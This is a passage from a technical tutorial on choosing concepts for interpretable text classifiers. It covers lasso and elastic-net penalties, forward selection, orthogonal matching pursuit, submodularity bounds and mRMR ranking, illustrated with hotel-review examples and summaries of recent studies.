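This soft-threshold formula moves the correlation $r$ towards zero by λ, and sets the weight to zero if $|r|$ is smaller than λ. A small step away from $w=0$ improves the fit at a rate of $|r|$ and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, so the step is worthwhile only if $|r|$ is larger than λ.

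Ridge regression penalises the squared weight, using $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ in place of $\lambda|w|$. The best weight is then $r/(1+\lambda)$, which is smaller than $r$ but zero only when $r$ is zero. A very small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty, so ridge regression shrinks weights without selecting concepts.

With several concepts, the residual takes the place of the label. The residual $e_i$ is the label minus the current prediction, and each concept's correlation with it is

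$$c_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_{ij}\,e_i.$$

Strictly, $c_j$ is a covariance, because the residual isn't rescaled to have a standard deviation of one. At the solution, every concept with a non-zero weight has $|c_j|=\lambda$, and every other concept has $|c_j|\le\lambda$. If we start with a high λ and gradually lower it, a concept enters the model when its $|c_j|$ reaches λ. A common algorithm, coordinate descent, updates the weights one at a time by applying the soft-threshold formula to $c_j+w_j$, and repeats until they stop changing.

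The same rule holds for logistic regression if the residual is the label, recoded as 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability, but the values of λ aren't comparable between the two losses. With two equally common classes, a concept whose correlation with the label is 0.60 enters at λ = 0.60 under squared error and at λ = 0.30 under the logistic formula above.

### The penalty path of the hotel concepts

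With squared error and standardised scores, we can follow the whole path by hand for the four hotel concepts. As before, the correlations with satisfaction are 0.60 for friendly staff (A), 0.58 for good service (B), 0.45 for a clean room (C) and 0.10 for breakfast (D). A and B correlate at 0.90 with each other and each correlates at 0.20 with C. D is uncorrelated with the rest.

At first the residual is the label, so A enters at λ = 0.60. As λ falls below 0.60, A's weight is 0.60 − λ and C's correlation with the residual is 0.45 − 0.20(0.60 − λ). This equals λ at 0.4125, so C enters second. Although B correlates much more strongly with satisfaction than C does, it enters third, at 0.3975, because A already accounts for most of that correlation. D enters at 0.10.

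| λ | A | B | C | D | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.110 |
| 0.40 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.207 |
| 0.20 | 0.287 | 0.087 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.411 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.340 | 0.100 | 0.489 |

L1 selects the best pair, A and C, only when λ is between 0.3975 and 0.4125, a range so narrow that a search could easily miss it. Benara and colleagues tried 20 penalties spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1. That grid would miss the pair because it has no value between 0.336, which would select A, B and C, and 0.483, which would select A alone.

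B is selected because the penalty shrinks A's weight well below its full value, which leaves part of A's signal in the residual. B carries nearly the same signal, so it can fit what remains. If A and C had their full unpenalised weights, B's correlation with the residual would be only 0.033, lower than D's 0.10.

If B is removed from the pool first, L1 selects only A and C for every λ between 0.10 and 0.4125. This band is about 20 times as wide as before and contains four values of the same grid. L1 handles moderate overlap well, but near-duplicates still need to be removed separately.

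### Refitting after selection

At λ = 0.40, L1 selects the best pair of concepts but gives them poor weights. The R² is 0.207, although the same two concepts can reach 0.473. The remedy is to use the penalised fit only to choose the concepts, then refit the head on them without the L1 penalty.

Refitting raises the weights on A and C from 0.198 and 0.010 to 0.531 and 0.344, which affects the explanation as well as the fit. Before refitting, the weight on friendly staff is 19 times the weight on a clean room, so a reader would think that cleanliness hardly counts. Afterwards it is about 1.5 times.

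Refitting doesn't remove a concept that was selected because of shrinkage. At λ = 0.20 the refitted model still contains B, with a weight of 0.175, but its R² of 0.479 is barely higher than the 0.473 of A and C alone. An unpenalised refit also gives unreliable individual weights to concepts as similar as A and B, because a large positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other can fit the data almost equally well. A light ridge penalty in the refit prevents this and keeps every selected concept.

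### Choosing λ

The standard way to choose λ is cross-validation:

1. Divide the training texts into five or ten parts, called folds.
2. Leave out one fold and fit the model on the others, once for each value of λ.
3. Measure the error of each fit on the fold left out.
4. Repeat for every fold, and choose the λ with the lowest average error.

Cross-validation finds a λ that predicts well, which tends to be too small for a short explanation. Lowering λ lets in more concepts and also reduces the shrinkage on those already there. In the hotel example, R² rises from 0.207 to 0.489 as λ falls from 0.40 to zero, mostly because the weights on A and C shrink less. With plenty of texts, cross-validation would still choose a λ close to zero and keep all four concepts.

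Refitting inside each fold separates the two effects. The refitted models have an R² of 0.360 with A alone, 0.473 with A and C, 0.479 with A, B and C, and 0.489 with all four, so the third and fourth concepts clearly contribute little. A common alternative is to take the largest λ whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest, which accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a shorter list.

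The selection also has to be repeated for each fold, using only that fold's training texts. If someone first selects ten concepts using all the texts and then cross-validates the head, the held-out texts have already influenced which concepts are in the model. A useless concept selected because of a chance correlation would then look useful on the held-out texts too.

Chance correlations also give a rough lower limit for λ. With 600 candidates and 500 texts, the largest chance correlation is around 0.15 at the start. Once the head has explained part of the label, this figure falls to somewhere above 0.1, because the residual varies less than the label did. If λ is below that, useless concepts start to enter.

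### When L1 finds the right set

When only some of the candidates affect the label, L1 can select exactly those if their effects are large enough compared with λ, there are enough texts, and the irrelevant concepts don't overlap too much with the relevant ones. Peng Zhao and Bin Yu made the last requirement precise in 2006 and called it the irrepresentable condition.

Suppose we use ordinary regression to predict an irrelevant concept's scores from those of the relevant concepts. We then add up the regression weights, reversing the sign of any that belongs to a concept with a negative effect on the label. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant concept. Otherwise, L1 will not reliably find the right set, however many texts there are.

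If A and C are the relevant concepts, predicting B from them gives weights of 0.896 and 0.021. These total 0.917, so the condition only just holds. B would have stayed out at every λ if its correlation with satisfaction had been 0.547, the value implied by its overlap with A and C. Its actual correlation is 0.58, and the excess is enough to bring it in. Chance can also produce an excess. At λ = 0.20, an irrelevant B would enter with only 0.017 of extra correlation with the residual, and the typical random error in that correlation is about 0.014 with 500 texts.

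Broad concepts cause a worse problem. Suppose we add a fictional concept F, "says the hotel is well run", which reflects both the staff and the room, and that predicting F from A and C gives each a weight of 0.6. The weights sum to 1.2, so the condition fails. F adds no information about satisfaction beyond A and C, but its correlation with satisfaction is 0.63, higher than A's or C's, so it enters first. No λ above zero selects A and C alone.

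Language models propose many concepts like F, so this failure is probably common in generated pools. Nobody can check the condition on a real pool without knowing which concepts are relevant. But before fitting, a reader can remove general concepts that summarise several specific ones, or decide to accept one general concept in place of two specific ones.

### The elastic net

The elastic net combines the L1 penalty with the squared penalty of ridge regression:

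$$\lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2\Big),$$

where α sets the mix. With α = 1 it is pure L1, and with α = 0 it is ridge. The L1 part still produces exact zeros. The squared part affects how the weight is divided among similar concepts.

If two concepts have identical columns of scores and need a combined weight of 0.4, the L1 penalty is the same whether the weights are 0.4 and 0 or 0.2 and 0.2, so the algorithm may keep either concept or both. The elastic net keeps both because its squared penalty is smaller for an even split (0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08) than for a single weight (0.4² = 0.16).

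The effect on near-duplicates is easy to calculate for the hotel concepts. A and B have the same correlation with C, and while both are in the model the difference between their weights is

$$w_A-w_B=\frac{r_A-r_B}{1-r_{AB}+\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_2=\lambda(1-\alpha)$ is the strength of the squared part. With pure L1 the difference is 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. With $\lambda_2=0.20$ it falls to 0.02/0.30, or 0.067. If the L1 part also has a strength of 0.20, the weights are 0.205 for A, 0.138 for B and 0.151 for C, so good service now counts almost as much as a clean room.

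The order in which concepts enter also changes. With $\lambda_2$ fixed at 0.20, A enters when the L1 penalty falls to 0.60, B at 0.52 and C at 0.417, and the best pair is never selected on its own.

Whether to keep both wordings of a question depends on the purpose. Keeping both can average out some of the language model's mistakes in answering them, and a scientist may want to see every concept related to an outcome. But someone limited to ten concepts would rather not use two of them on the same thing.

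The squared part of an elastic net can be very weak. Sun and colleagues use an elastic net to fit the final layer of their text classifiers, with λ = 0.0007 and α = 0.99. That gives a $\lambda_2$ of 0.000007, far too small to keep both of two concepts with a correlation of 0.90 in the model. In practice their penalty behaves like L1 except on almost identical columns.

### More than two classes

With 476 concepts and 14 classes, the linear head of Sun and colleagues' DBpedia model has 6,664 weights. The ordinary L1 penalty applies to each weight separately, so it shortens the list of concepts for each class but doesn't necessarily remove many concepts from the model. If each class used ten concepts and no two classes shared any, the model would still use 140 concepts.

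A group penalty treats all the weights of a concept as one unit:

$$\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\sum_c W_{cj}^2}.$$

The square root is the length of the concept's weight vector. Each concept also has a vector of correlations with the residuals, one for each class, and the concept now enters the model only when the length of this vector reaches λ. Otherwise all its weights are zero.

The two penalties can select different concepts first. In a fictional four-class news task, suppose "quotes an official" has an absolute correlation of 0.3 with the residual of every class, and "reports a match result" has 0.5 with sports and zero with the others. As λ decreases, the ordinary penalty selects "reports a match result" first, at λ = 0.5, and "quotes an official" at 0.3. The group penalty selects "quotes an official" first, at $\lambda=\sqrt{4\times0.3^2}=0.6$.

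A group penalty is better when a language model scores every new text, because the amount of scoring depends on how many concepts the whole model uses. The ordinary L1 penalty is better when the goal is a short explanation for each class, since a concept that enters under a group penalty usually gets a non-zero weight for every class. A practitioner can also combine the two by selecting concepts with a group penalty and then fitting the head on them with an ordinary L1 penalty.

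The multi-task elastic net combines a group penalty with a squared penalty. It is meant for problems with several numerical outputs rather than several classes. Benara and colleagues used it in the best-documented example of this kind of selection on text.

### From 674 questions to 29

Benara and colleagues used 674 questions, which GPT-4 wrote in response to six prompts, to predict brain activity. The brain scanner measures about 100,000 small regions, and they compressed each moment's measurements into 100 numbers. Selecting questions separately for each of these 100 outputs could have kept most of the questions overall. The multi-task penalty selects one set of questions for all the outputs.

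They ran the selection at each of the 20 penalties, then fitted a ridge regression on the selected questions, choosing the ridge strength by cross-validation. For one of their three listeners, 29 questions gave an average correlation of 0.122 between predicted and measured activity. The interpretable baseline reached 0.118 with 985 features, each a statistic about how often words occur together. All 674 questions reached 0.141 for the same listener, so the selected 4% kept 87% of the full set's correlation.

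The lead over the baseline is small and was measured on only one person and two test stories. The compression is more impressive, because it cut the number of questions by 96% and left a model that fits on one page.

That page also shows how much redundancy an elastic net can leave. The 29 questions include both "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?" Three more are about dialogue, three about sensations, and two each about time, planning, physical action and philosophical thoughts. In all, 16 of the 29 cover seven subjects, even though five of the six prompts asked GPT-4 for questions that don't overlap. A check for near-duplicates before fitting would almost certainly have caught the two location questions.

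Benara and colleagues rank the 29 questions by average absolute weight, scaled so that the top question has a weight of 1. The two location questions come last, with weights of 0.547 and 0.545, the even split that a squared penalty produces. If there had been only one location question, its weight would have been close to their sum, about 1.09, and it would have ranked first. A reader who took the ranking at face value would therefore conclude that location matters least.

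Some of the same researchers later switched to stability selection, which repeats a sparse fit on random parts of the data and keeps the features it selects often. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce 606 questions to 35. These gave an average correlation of 0.097 across three listeners, 13.9% better than the 985-feature baseline. This correlation is lower than the earlier 0.122 mainly because it is an average over three people, while 0.122 came from the listener whose activity was easiest to predict.

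The 35 questions also worked for five people whose data was not used to choose them. Across all eight people, the questions predicted brain activity 12.0% better than features taken directly from the language model LLaMA. With only five stories of training data per person, the advantage was 43%.

In *Open reviews* (2026), a reviewer of this study raises two problems with that comparison. The questions were selected using the full training set, so the models "trained on five stories" had indirectly benefited from many hours of data. There are also more than a thousand LLaMA features, so the advantage may come from having fewer features rather than from using readable questions. The reviewer suggests selecting 35 of LLaMA's own features in the same way and comparing the two sets. That would be a fair test, and anyone who claims that a short list of concepts beats a long embedding should run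 it. The reviewer also points out that the correlations behind the 43% are tiny, roughly 0.02.

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, avoid the first problem by running both the lasso selection and the ridge refit inside five-fold cross-validation. Their candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. Eight people listened to 200 sentences in the scanner, and these features predicted their brain activity better than Benara and colleagues' questions did.

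Here the lasso keeps an average of 18 features out of about 32,000, selecting separately for each small region of the brain. Even so, one feature, for descriptions of places and scenes, appeared in 156 of the 160 models for regions that respond to abstract language. But two of the frequently selected features tracked only the number of words or word pieces in the sentence. L1 selects any feature that helps prediction, and text length often does, so it is sensible to include length as a separate column and see which concepts are still selected. Similarly, Lepori and colleagues' refit always includes a measure of how predictable the sentence is, whatever the lasso selects, so the other features have to improve on its predictions.

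### Keeping the largest weights

A penalty gives no direct control over the number of concepts. One way to meet a budget is to fit the L1 model with a moderate λ, rank the concepts by the size of their weights, and keep the top r. With several classes, Wang and Paschke add up a concept's absolute weights over all the classes:

$$I_j=\sum_c|W_{cj}|.$$

They do this for images, at each branching point of their decision tree, and then train new weights on the concepts they keep.

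Ranking works well on the hotel example. At λ = 0.20 the three largest weights are 0.287 for A, 0.175 for C and 0.087 for B, so the top two are A and C. The same two rank highest at every λ below 0.4125. This is an advantage over adjusting λ until exactly two concepts remain, because λ no longer has to fall within the narrow band.

But the ranking still has the problem of divided weights. If Benara and colleagues had kept only their top 27 questions, they would have lost both location questions, and with them a subject that deserved a place near the top. The elastic net makes this more likely. On the hotel concepts, a squared penalty with $\lambda_2=0.50$ and an L1 part of 0.20 gives B a weight of 0.135 and C a weight of 0.126, so the top two are A and B again. Summing weights over classes also favours concepts that are slightly useful everywhere. With 14 classes, a concept with a weight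 of 0.1 in each totals 1.4 and outranks one with a weight of 0.9 in a single class, even if that class depends on it.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) also ranks text features by their L1 logistic weights. It notes that these weights are biased and depend on how many features are in the fit. It therefore fits several models and ranks each feature by its median position across them, which favours features that consistently rank high.

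### Concepts that stand in for something else

A concept can get a large weight because it correlates with another property of the texts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from American politics. Mentions of national parks help predict a speaker's party because public land is concentrated in certain states, although parks are not themselves a partisan subject. Similarly, in hotel reviews, "mentions the pool" might predict satisfaction only because resorts get better reviews than airport hotels.

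Xu and colleagues keep the lasso but change the data it is fitted to. They divide the texts into groups, such as types of hotel, and subtract each group's average from its scores and labels. This leaves only differences within groups, so a concept that merely identifies resorts no longer helps predict the label. They also give texts from small groups more weight so that large groups don't dominate the fit.

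The test used summaries of bills from the US Congress, arranged so that the true differences between two collections were known. The candidates were sparse-autoencoder features, and a language model described each one in words after it was selected. The task was to find three differences within topics that were rare in one of the collections. In the hardest version, plain L1 selection scored 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true differences. Subtracting group averages raised the score to 0.38, and also weighting the small groups raised it to 0.53.

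Subtraction fails when a concept has opposite effects in different groups. "Says the bar stays open late" might go with satisfied guests in city hotels and dissatisfied ones in family resorts, and the two effects could cancel out. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second copy of each column that equals the concept's score in one group and zero elsewhere, so that the lasso can give each group its own weight. This was the only method that worked when they built such reversals into the data. Without reversals, it did slightly worse than plain L1 because it adds hundreds or thousands of columns that are mostly zeros. The extra columns are therefore worth adding only for a grouping that could plausibly reverse an effect.

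## Adding one concept at a time: forward selection and its variants

Forward selection controls the number of concepts directly, unlike a penalty. At each step, it adds the concept that most improves the fit given those already selected, and it stops when it reaches the maximum number allowed.

### The algorithm and its cost

1. Begin with no concepts, so that the head makes the same prediction for every text.
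2. For each remaining candidate, fit the head on the concepts chosen so far plus that candidate.
3. Keep the candidate whose fit has the lowest loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k concepts.

On the four hotel concepts, with R² as the measure of fit, each candidate would bring these gains:

| Candidate | First step | After A | After A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: friendly staff | 0.360 | | |
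| B: good service | 0.336 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| C: clean room | 0.203 | 0.113 | |
| D: breakfast | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Forward selection picks A, then C, which brings R² to 0.473. This is the best pair, and the method finds it even though the near-duplicate B is still in the pool. With a budget of three, it also adds D (breakfast), because B would now improve the fit even less.

With M candidates and a budget of k, the procedure fits the head $kM-k(k-1)/2$ times. For 500 candidates and ten concepts that is 4,955 fits, against 2.5 × 10²⁰ for an exhaustive search. Under squared error, the gains don't even require separate fits. Each one equals

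$$\text{gain}_j=\frac{c_j^2}{v_j},$$

where $c_j$ is the concept's covariance with the current residual, and $v_j$ is the share of the concept's own variance that the chosen concepts cannot predict. For B after A, this is 0.04² / 0.19, or 0.008. Logistic regression has no such formula, so the 4,955 fits are real ones, though each is small.

The best of several hundred candidates may be the best by luck. After A and C, 52.7% of the variance in satisfaction remains unexplained. A useless concept with a chance correlation of 0.15, about the largest to expect from 600 candidates and 500 texts, would appear to add 0.15² × 0.527, or about 0.012. That is more than breakfast adds, so the third step would probably pick a useless concept. Ordinary significance tests don't protect against this, because they are valid only for a concept chosen before looking at the data. At the usual 5% level, about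 30 of 600 useless concepts would pass. It is safer to measure each gain on texts that were not used to choose the concept.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) avoids fitting the head for every candidate. At each step it computes the covariance $c_j$ between each candidate $j$ and the current residual, adds the candidate with the largest $|c_j|$, and refits the head on all the chosen concepts. Choosing ten concepts from 500 candidates then takes ten fits instead of 4,955. "Orthogonal" refers to the refit, which under squared error leaves a residual uncorrelated with every concept chosen so far.

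The hotel concepts enter in the same order as before. After A is added, the covariances are 0.04 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.10 for D. After C is added, they are 0.033 for B and 0.10 for D. On the L1 path, by contrast, shrinkage caused B to enter long before D.

OMP is forward selection without the division by $v_j$. That division raises the gain of a near-duplicate, whose $v_j$ is small. Suppose breakfast had a correlation of 0.07 with satisfaction instead of 0.10. In the third step, forward selection would then choose B, whose gain is 0.0058 against 0.0049 for breakfast. OMP would still choose breakfast, because 0.07 is larger than B's 0.033. Forward selection fits slightly better here, but someone who wants ten different reasons in an explanation may prefer OMP's choice.

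### When two concepts work only together

Both methods judge candidates one at a time, so they can miss concepts that are useful only in combination. Take two more fictional concepts, G, "says the hotel was cheap", and H, "says the hotel was luxurious", each scored on a continuous scale. Cheap hotels are rarely luxurious, so the two scores have a correlation of −0.90. Each has a correlation of only 0.20 with satisfaction, because guests like a low price and they like luxury. But a guest who got both is delighted, and one who got neither is furious. Using the formula for two concepts,

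$$R^2=\frac{0.04+0.04+2\times0.04\times0.90}{1-0.81}=0.80.$$

Each concept explains 4% of the variance alone, and together they explain 80%.

A third candidate, "says the bed was comfortable", has a correlation of 0.30 with satisfaction and none with G or H. With a budget of two, forward selection takes the bed first (0.09) and then G or H (0.04), for a total of 0.13. The best pair, G and H, reaches 0.80. With a budget of three, forward selection would select both G and H, because adding the second of them would gain 0.76.

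R² is therefore not submodular in general. If a function is submodular, adding an item to a set never raises its value by more than adding the same item to a smaller set inside it. Here, adding H raises R² by 0.04 when H is the first concept chosen, but by 0.76 when G has already been chosen.

These numbers are extreme, but embedding scores can produce the same pattern. A review that discusses the staff may score high on both "the staff were friendly" and "the staff were rude", because both are about staff. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, and correlations of 0.20 and −0.20 with satisfaction, each again explains 4% of the variance in satisfaction and together they explain 80%. The difference between the scores predicts satisfaction, and the head can use it by giving them weights of opposite sign. A duplicate filter that drops one concept from every pair whose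 scores correlate above 0.85 would make that difference unavailable before selection begins.

L1-penalised fitting handles such pairs better because it can raise both weights at once. In the example with the bed, G and H enter together at λ = 0.20. At λ = 0.10, G and H each have a weight of 1.0 and the bed has a weight of 0.20, so keeping the two concepts with the largest weights gives the best pair.

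### How far greedy selection can fall short

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, worked out how much this kind of combination can cost. Their submodularity ratio compares what a group of concepts adds one by one with what it adds jointly. For a set function $f$, such as R², a set $U$ and a group size k, it is

$$\gamma_{U,k}=\min_{\substack{L\subseteq U,\;|S|\le k\\ S\cap L=\emptyset}}\;\frac{\sum_{x\in S}\big[f(L\cup\{x\})-f(L)\big]}{f(L\cup S)-f(L)}.$$

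Here $L$ is a set of concepts already in the model and $S$ is a group that might be added. The minimum gives the worst-case ratio, which is at least 1 for a submodular function. When G and H are added to an empty model, their individual gains sum to 0.08 and their joint gain is 0.80, so the ratio is 0.10.

The ratio leads to a guarantee in a few steps. Suppose forward selection has reached an R² of $f$, while the best set of k concepts has an R² of OPT. Adding that whole set would raise R² by at least OPT − $f$. By the definition of γ, the individual gains of its members add up to at least γ(OPT − $f$). There are at most k of them, so at least one has a gain of γ(OPT − $f$)/k or more. Forward selection takes the largest gain on offer, so every step closes at least a fraction γ/k of the remaining gap. After k steps,

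$$R^2\;\ge\;\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{k}\big)^k\Big)\,\text{OPT}\;\ge\;(1-e^{-\gamma})\,\text{OPT},$$

with γ calculated for $U$ equal to the set that forward selection chose. At γ = 1 this promises 63% of the best possible R², the same as for a submodular function. At γ = 0.10 it promises only 9.5%. In the example with the bed, forward selection got 0.13 out of 0.80, or 16%.

Earlier guarantees depended only on how strongly the concepts correlate with one another. A common measure is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which for two concepts is one minus the absolute correlation. It is 0.10 both for G and H and for A and B. But forward selection handles A and B well, because their individual gains add up to 0.696 and their joint gain is only 0.368. The submodularity ratio differs between the two pairs because it also depends on the label. Das and Kempe proved that this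 ratio is never lower than the smallest eigenvalue among groups of up to 2k concepts. Their guarantee for OMP multiplies γ by that eigenvalue, so it is weaker than the one for forward selection whenever concepts are correlated.

Das and Kempe compared the methods with exhaustive search on Boston house prices (15 features), life expectancy in 65 countries (29 indicators) and artificial data (29 features), selecting two to eight features each time. Forward selection was always optimal or nearly optimal. OMP was slightly worse, L1 was somewhat worse than OMP, and ranking by individual correlation was the worst. On the real data the submodularity ratio was usually below 0.4, which guarantees at most about a third of the best possible R². The guarantee is this low because the ratio takes into account even groups of features that barely improve the fit. When Das and Kempe ignored groups that could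 raise the current R² by no more than a fifth, the ratio was 0.8 or higher.

Computing the ratio requires checking a vast number of subsets, so nobody can use it to certify a selection from 500 concepts. The ratio still explains why greedy selection usually works and identifies the kind of pool on which greedy selection fails. The experiments also measured fit on the data used for selection, which favours the method that fits that data most closely. In Jeong and colleagues' tests on tabular data, forward selection did only slightly better than L1 on new data. Neither comparison used concepts proposed by a language model.

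### Removing and swapping

Forward selection never removes a concept, even if later choices make it redundant. For example, the broad concept F, "says the hotel is well run", has a correlation of 0.63 with satisfaction but adds nothing to A and C together. If the pool contains A, C, D and F, forward selection picks F first and then A, for an R² of 0.441, while the best pair, A and C, has an R² of 0.473. It picks C third, which makes F redundant.

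Several repairs are available:

- **Backward steps.** After each addition, drop any concept whose removal costs almost nothing. Here F goes as soon as C arrives, which leaves A and C. Tong Zhang analysed a method of this kind in 2008.
- **Swaps.** Once the budget is full, try exchanging each chosen concept for each unchosen one, keep the best exchange if it improves the fit, and repeat until nothing helps. Swapping F for C gives the best pair, and so does swapping the bed for the missing half of G and H. With ten concepts out of 500, one round takes 4,900 fits, about as many as the original selection.
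- **Backward elimination.** Start with every concept and remove the least useful one at a time. In the example with the bed, the full set reaches 0.89. Removing the bed costs 0.09 and removing G or H costs 0.76, so the bed goes first and the pair survives.

Backward elimination is the best of these methods at accounting for combinations of concepts because it starts with all of them, but this also makes its first fit the hardest. With 600 concepts and 500 texts, an unpenalised head can fit the training labels perfectly in many different ways, so the first removals are arbitrary. Going from 500 concepts to ten would also take 125,195 fits if each possible removal were fitted separately. Swaps are usually the better choice, though they can still fail when three or more concepts are useful only together.

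### Ranking by relevance and redundancy

Another approach is to skip the head entirely during selection and put all the candidates in order. Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance ranking (mRMR) starts with the concept most informative about the label. It then repeatedly adds the one with the highest score

$$I(c;y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}I(c;s),$$

where $S$ is the set already chosen and $y$ the label. The first term is relevance and the second is average redundancy. $I$ is mutual information,

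$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)},$$

which is zero when two variables are independent and, unlike correlation, picks up relationships of any shape.

If we use absolute correlations instead of mutual information, we can rank the hotel concepts by hand. A comes first. The second-round scores are 0.58 − 0.90 = −0.32 for B, 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 for C and 0.10 for D, so C is next. In the third round, B has an average redundancy of 0.55 and a score of 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03, so D comes third with 0.10. The order is A, C, D, B, the same as with forward selection.

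The two methods give different results when overlap is helpful. Once G is selected, the luxury concept H would score 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70, although adding it would raise R² from 0.04 to 0.80. Using mutual information would lead to a similar result, since it ignores the direction of a relationship. A concept unrelated to everything scores zero and would rank above H. The scores therefore provide no natural stopping point, and a ranking that looks diverse can be full of useless concepts towards the end.

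Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, use mRMR for image classifiers. They rank the concepts once, then train a separate linear head on the first 8, the first 16, the first 32 and so on, all on top of one shared network. Someone using the finished model can choose a shorter or longer explanation without retraining. These are the results for photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 concepts that people had annotated:

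| Concepts used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% |
| 16 | 63.2% |
| 32 | 71.8% |
| 64 | 73.2% |
| 112 | 73.2% |

The order in which concepts are added matters a great deal when only a few are used. With eight concepts, the mRMR model had an F1 score of about 34%, while a model that added concepts in random order scored about 3% (F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found). With all 112 concepts, the two models performed equally well, as one would expect.

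A random order is easy to beat, however. Chen and colleagues also ordered the concepts by their weights in the full head and got nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.93. When they simulated a person correcting wrong concept scores in order of weight, accuracy recovered along almost the same curve. On these birds, the redundancy term may have added little to an ordinary ranking by weight. It should matter more in a pool where a language model has written the same concept five ways, but this is a guess that still needs to be tested on text.

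### Selecting without labels

All the rules so far need labelled texts. *Concepts from Representations*, by Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), applies the same greedy idea to a target that needs none: the embeddings of the inputs themselves. If $I_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and the columns of $R_S$ are the embeddings of the concepts in $S$, the aim is

$$\min_S\;\sum_i\min_{\beta_i}\lVert I_i-R_S\,\beta_i\rVert^2.$$

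The method chooses concepts whose embeddings can be mixed in different proportions to reproduce every image's embedding as closely as possible. Each step adds the concept that lowers the total error most. A near-duplicate of a chosen concept adds little because its embedding points in almost the same direction. The algorithm also excludes any concept whose embedding is an exact combination of those already chosen. The first line of the published pseudocode picks the concept with the largest error, which looks like a mistake; it should probably pick the one with the smallest.

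On three image datasets, this rule gave higher accuracy than random sampling or clustering the concepts into k groups, most clearly when few concepts were allowed. Accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and had almost stopped rising at 300. The full system averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original embeddings. The system's average depends on how Gong and colleagues generated and scored concepts as well as how they selected them.

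The method would carry over to text if one model embeds both the reviews and the concepts. However, it favours concepts that capture whatever varies most among the reviews. Hotel reviews differ much more in whether they discuss breakfast, the pool or the location than in the few words that separate a satisfied guest from a disappointed one. The method could therefore select "mentions breakfast" early, even though that concept is nearly useless for predicting satisfaction. Gong and colleagues reduce this risk by having a language model score every candidate for its relevance to the task and discarding low scorers before selection. If even a few hundred labelled texts are available, it makes sense to use the labels to select concepts.

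### Adding concepts until the set is complete

The next two systems work on text and pick from a fixed pool of concepts, unlike Ludan and colleagues' procedure, which asks a language model to propose new concepts from misclassified examples.

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) starts from a language model already fine-tuned for the task, such as BERT. Its system, CT-CBM, scores each concept by multiplying two numbers.

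The first is importance. They represent a concept as a direction in the model's embedding space, the average embedding of texts that have the concept minus the average of those that don't. For each training text, the integrated gradients method estimates how much each dimension of the embedding contributed to the score of the correct class. The concept's importance is the absolute dot product of those contributions with its direction, averaged over all training texts.

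The second is identifiability, or how easily the concept can be read off the embedding. It is the F1 score of a rule that predicts a concept is present if the text's embedding lies further along the concept's direction than the median text's. Because the rule predicts that the concept is present in half of all texts, rare concepts score low. A concept that applies to 10% of texts can reach an F1 of at most 0.33 even if the embedding separates it perfectly, while one that applies to 40% can reach 0.89. In hotel reviews, "mentions the staff" would therefore score higher than "reports bedbugs", however strongly bedbugs affect satisfaction.

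Selection then runs as follows:

1. Group the concepts that tend to occur in the same texts.
2. Take high-scoring concepts from each group in turn until at least 99% of the training texts have one or more of them.
3. Train two classifiers. One uses only the chosen concepts, and the other also has a residual layer, an uninterpretable shortcut from the embedding to the label.
4. If the first classifier reaches at least 95% of the second one's performance, stop and discard the shortcut. Otherwise add a concept from each group and return to step 3.

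The shortcut can pick up anything the concepts miss, so Bhan and colleagues treat the set of concepts as complete once the shortcut no longer helps much. The margin is fairly loose. If the classifier is right 91% of the time with the shortcut, 86.5% without it is enough.

With BERT as the base, they compared the selected concepts with the method of Tan and colleagues, which used the whole pool:

| Dataset | Whole pool | Selected concepts | BERT, no concepts |
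|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.1% with 41 | 90.6% with 12 | 91.0% |
| DBpedia | 99.5% with 63 | 99.5% with 18 | 99.4% |
| Ledgar (contract clauses) | 97.0% with 78 | 96.1% with 13 | 95.6% |
| Medical Abstracts | 56.7% with 57 | 56.7% with 15 | 62.7% |
| Movie Genre | 91.6% with 68 | 92.7% with 14 | 91.7% |

Dropping 70% to 83% of the concepts did not lower performance on four datasets and lowered it by 0.9 points on the fifth. The classifier also detected the remaining concepts more accurately, with F1 scores 6 to 16 points higher, though some of that gain should come from the selection rule favouring easily detected concepts.

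How much of this is due to the scores? Bhan and colleagues replaced parts of the procedure on three datasets:

| Version | AG News | DBpedia | Movie Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 90.6% with 12 | 99.5% with 18 | 92.7% with 14 |
| No grouping | 90.4% with 19 | 99.4% with 26 | 92.1% with 24 |
| No identifiability | 91.2% with 14 | 99.3% with 18 | 91.2% with 13 |
| Random importance (average of 10 runs) | 90.5% with 13.5 | 99.5% with 18.9 | 91.7% with 14.1 |

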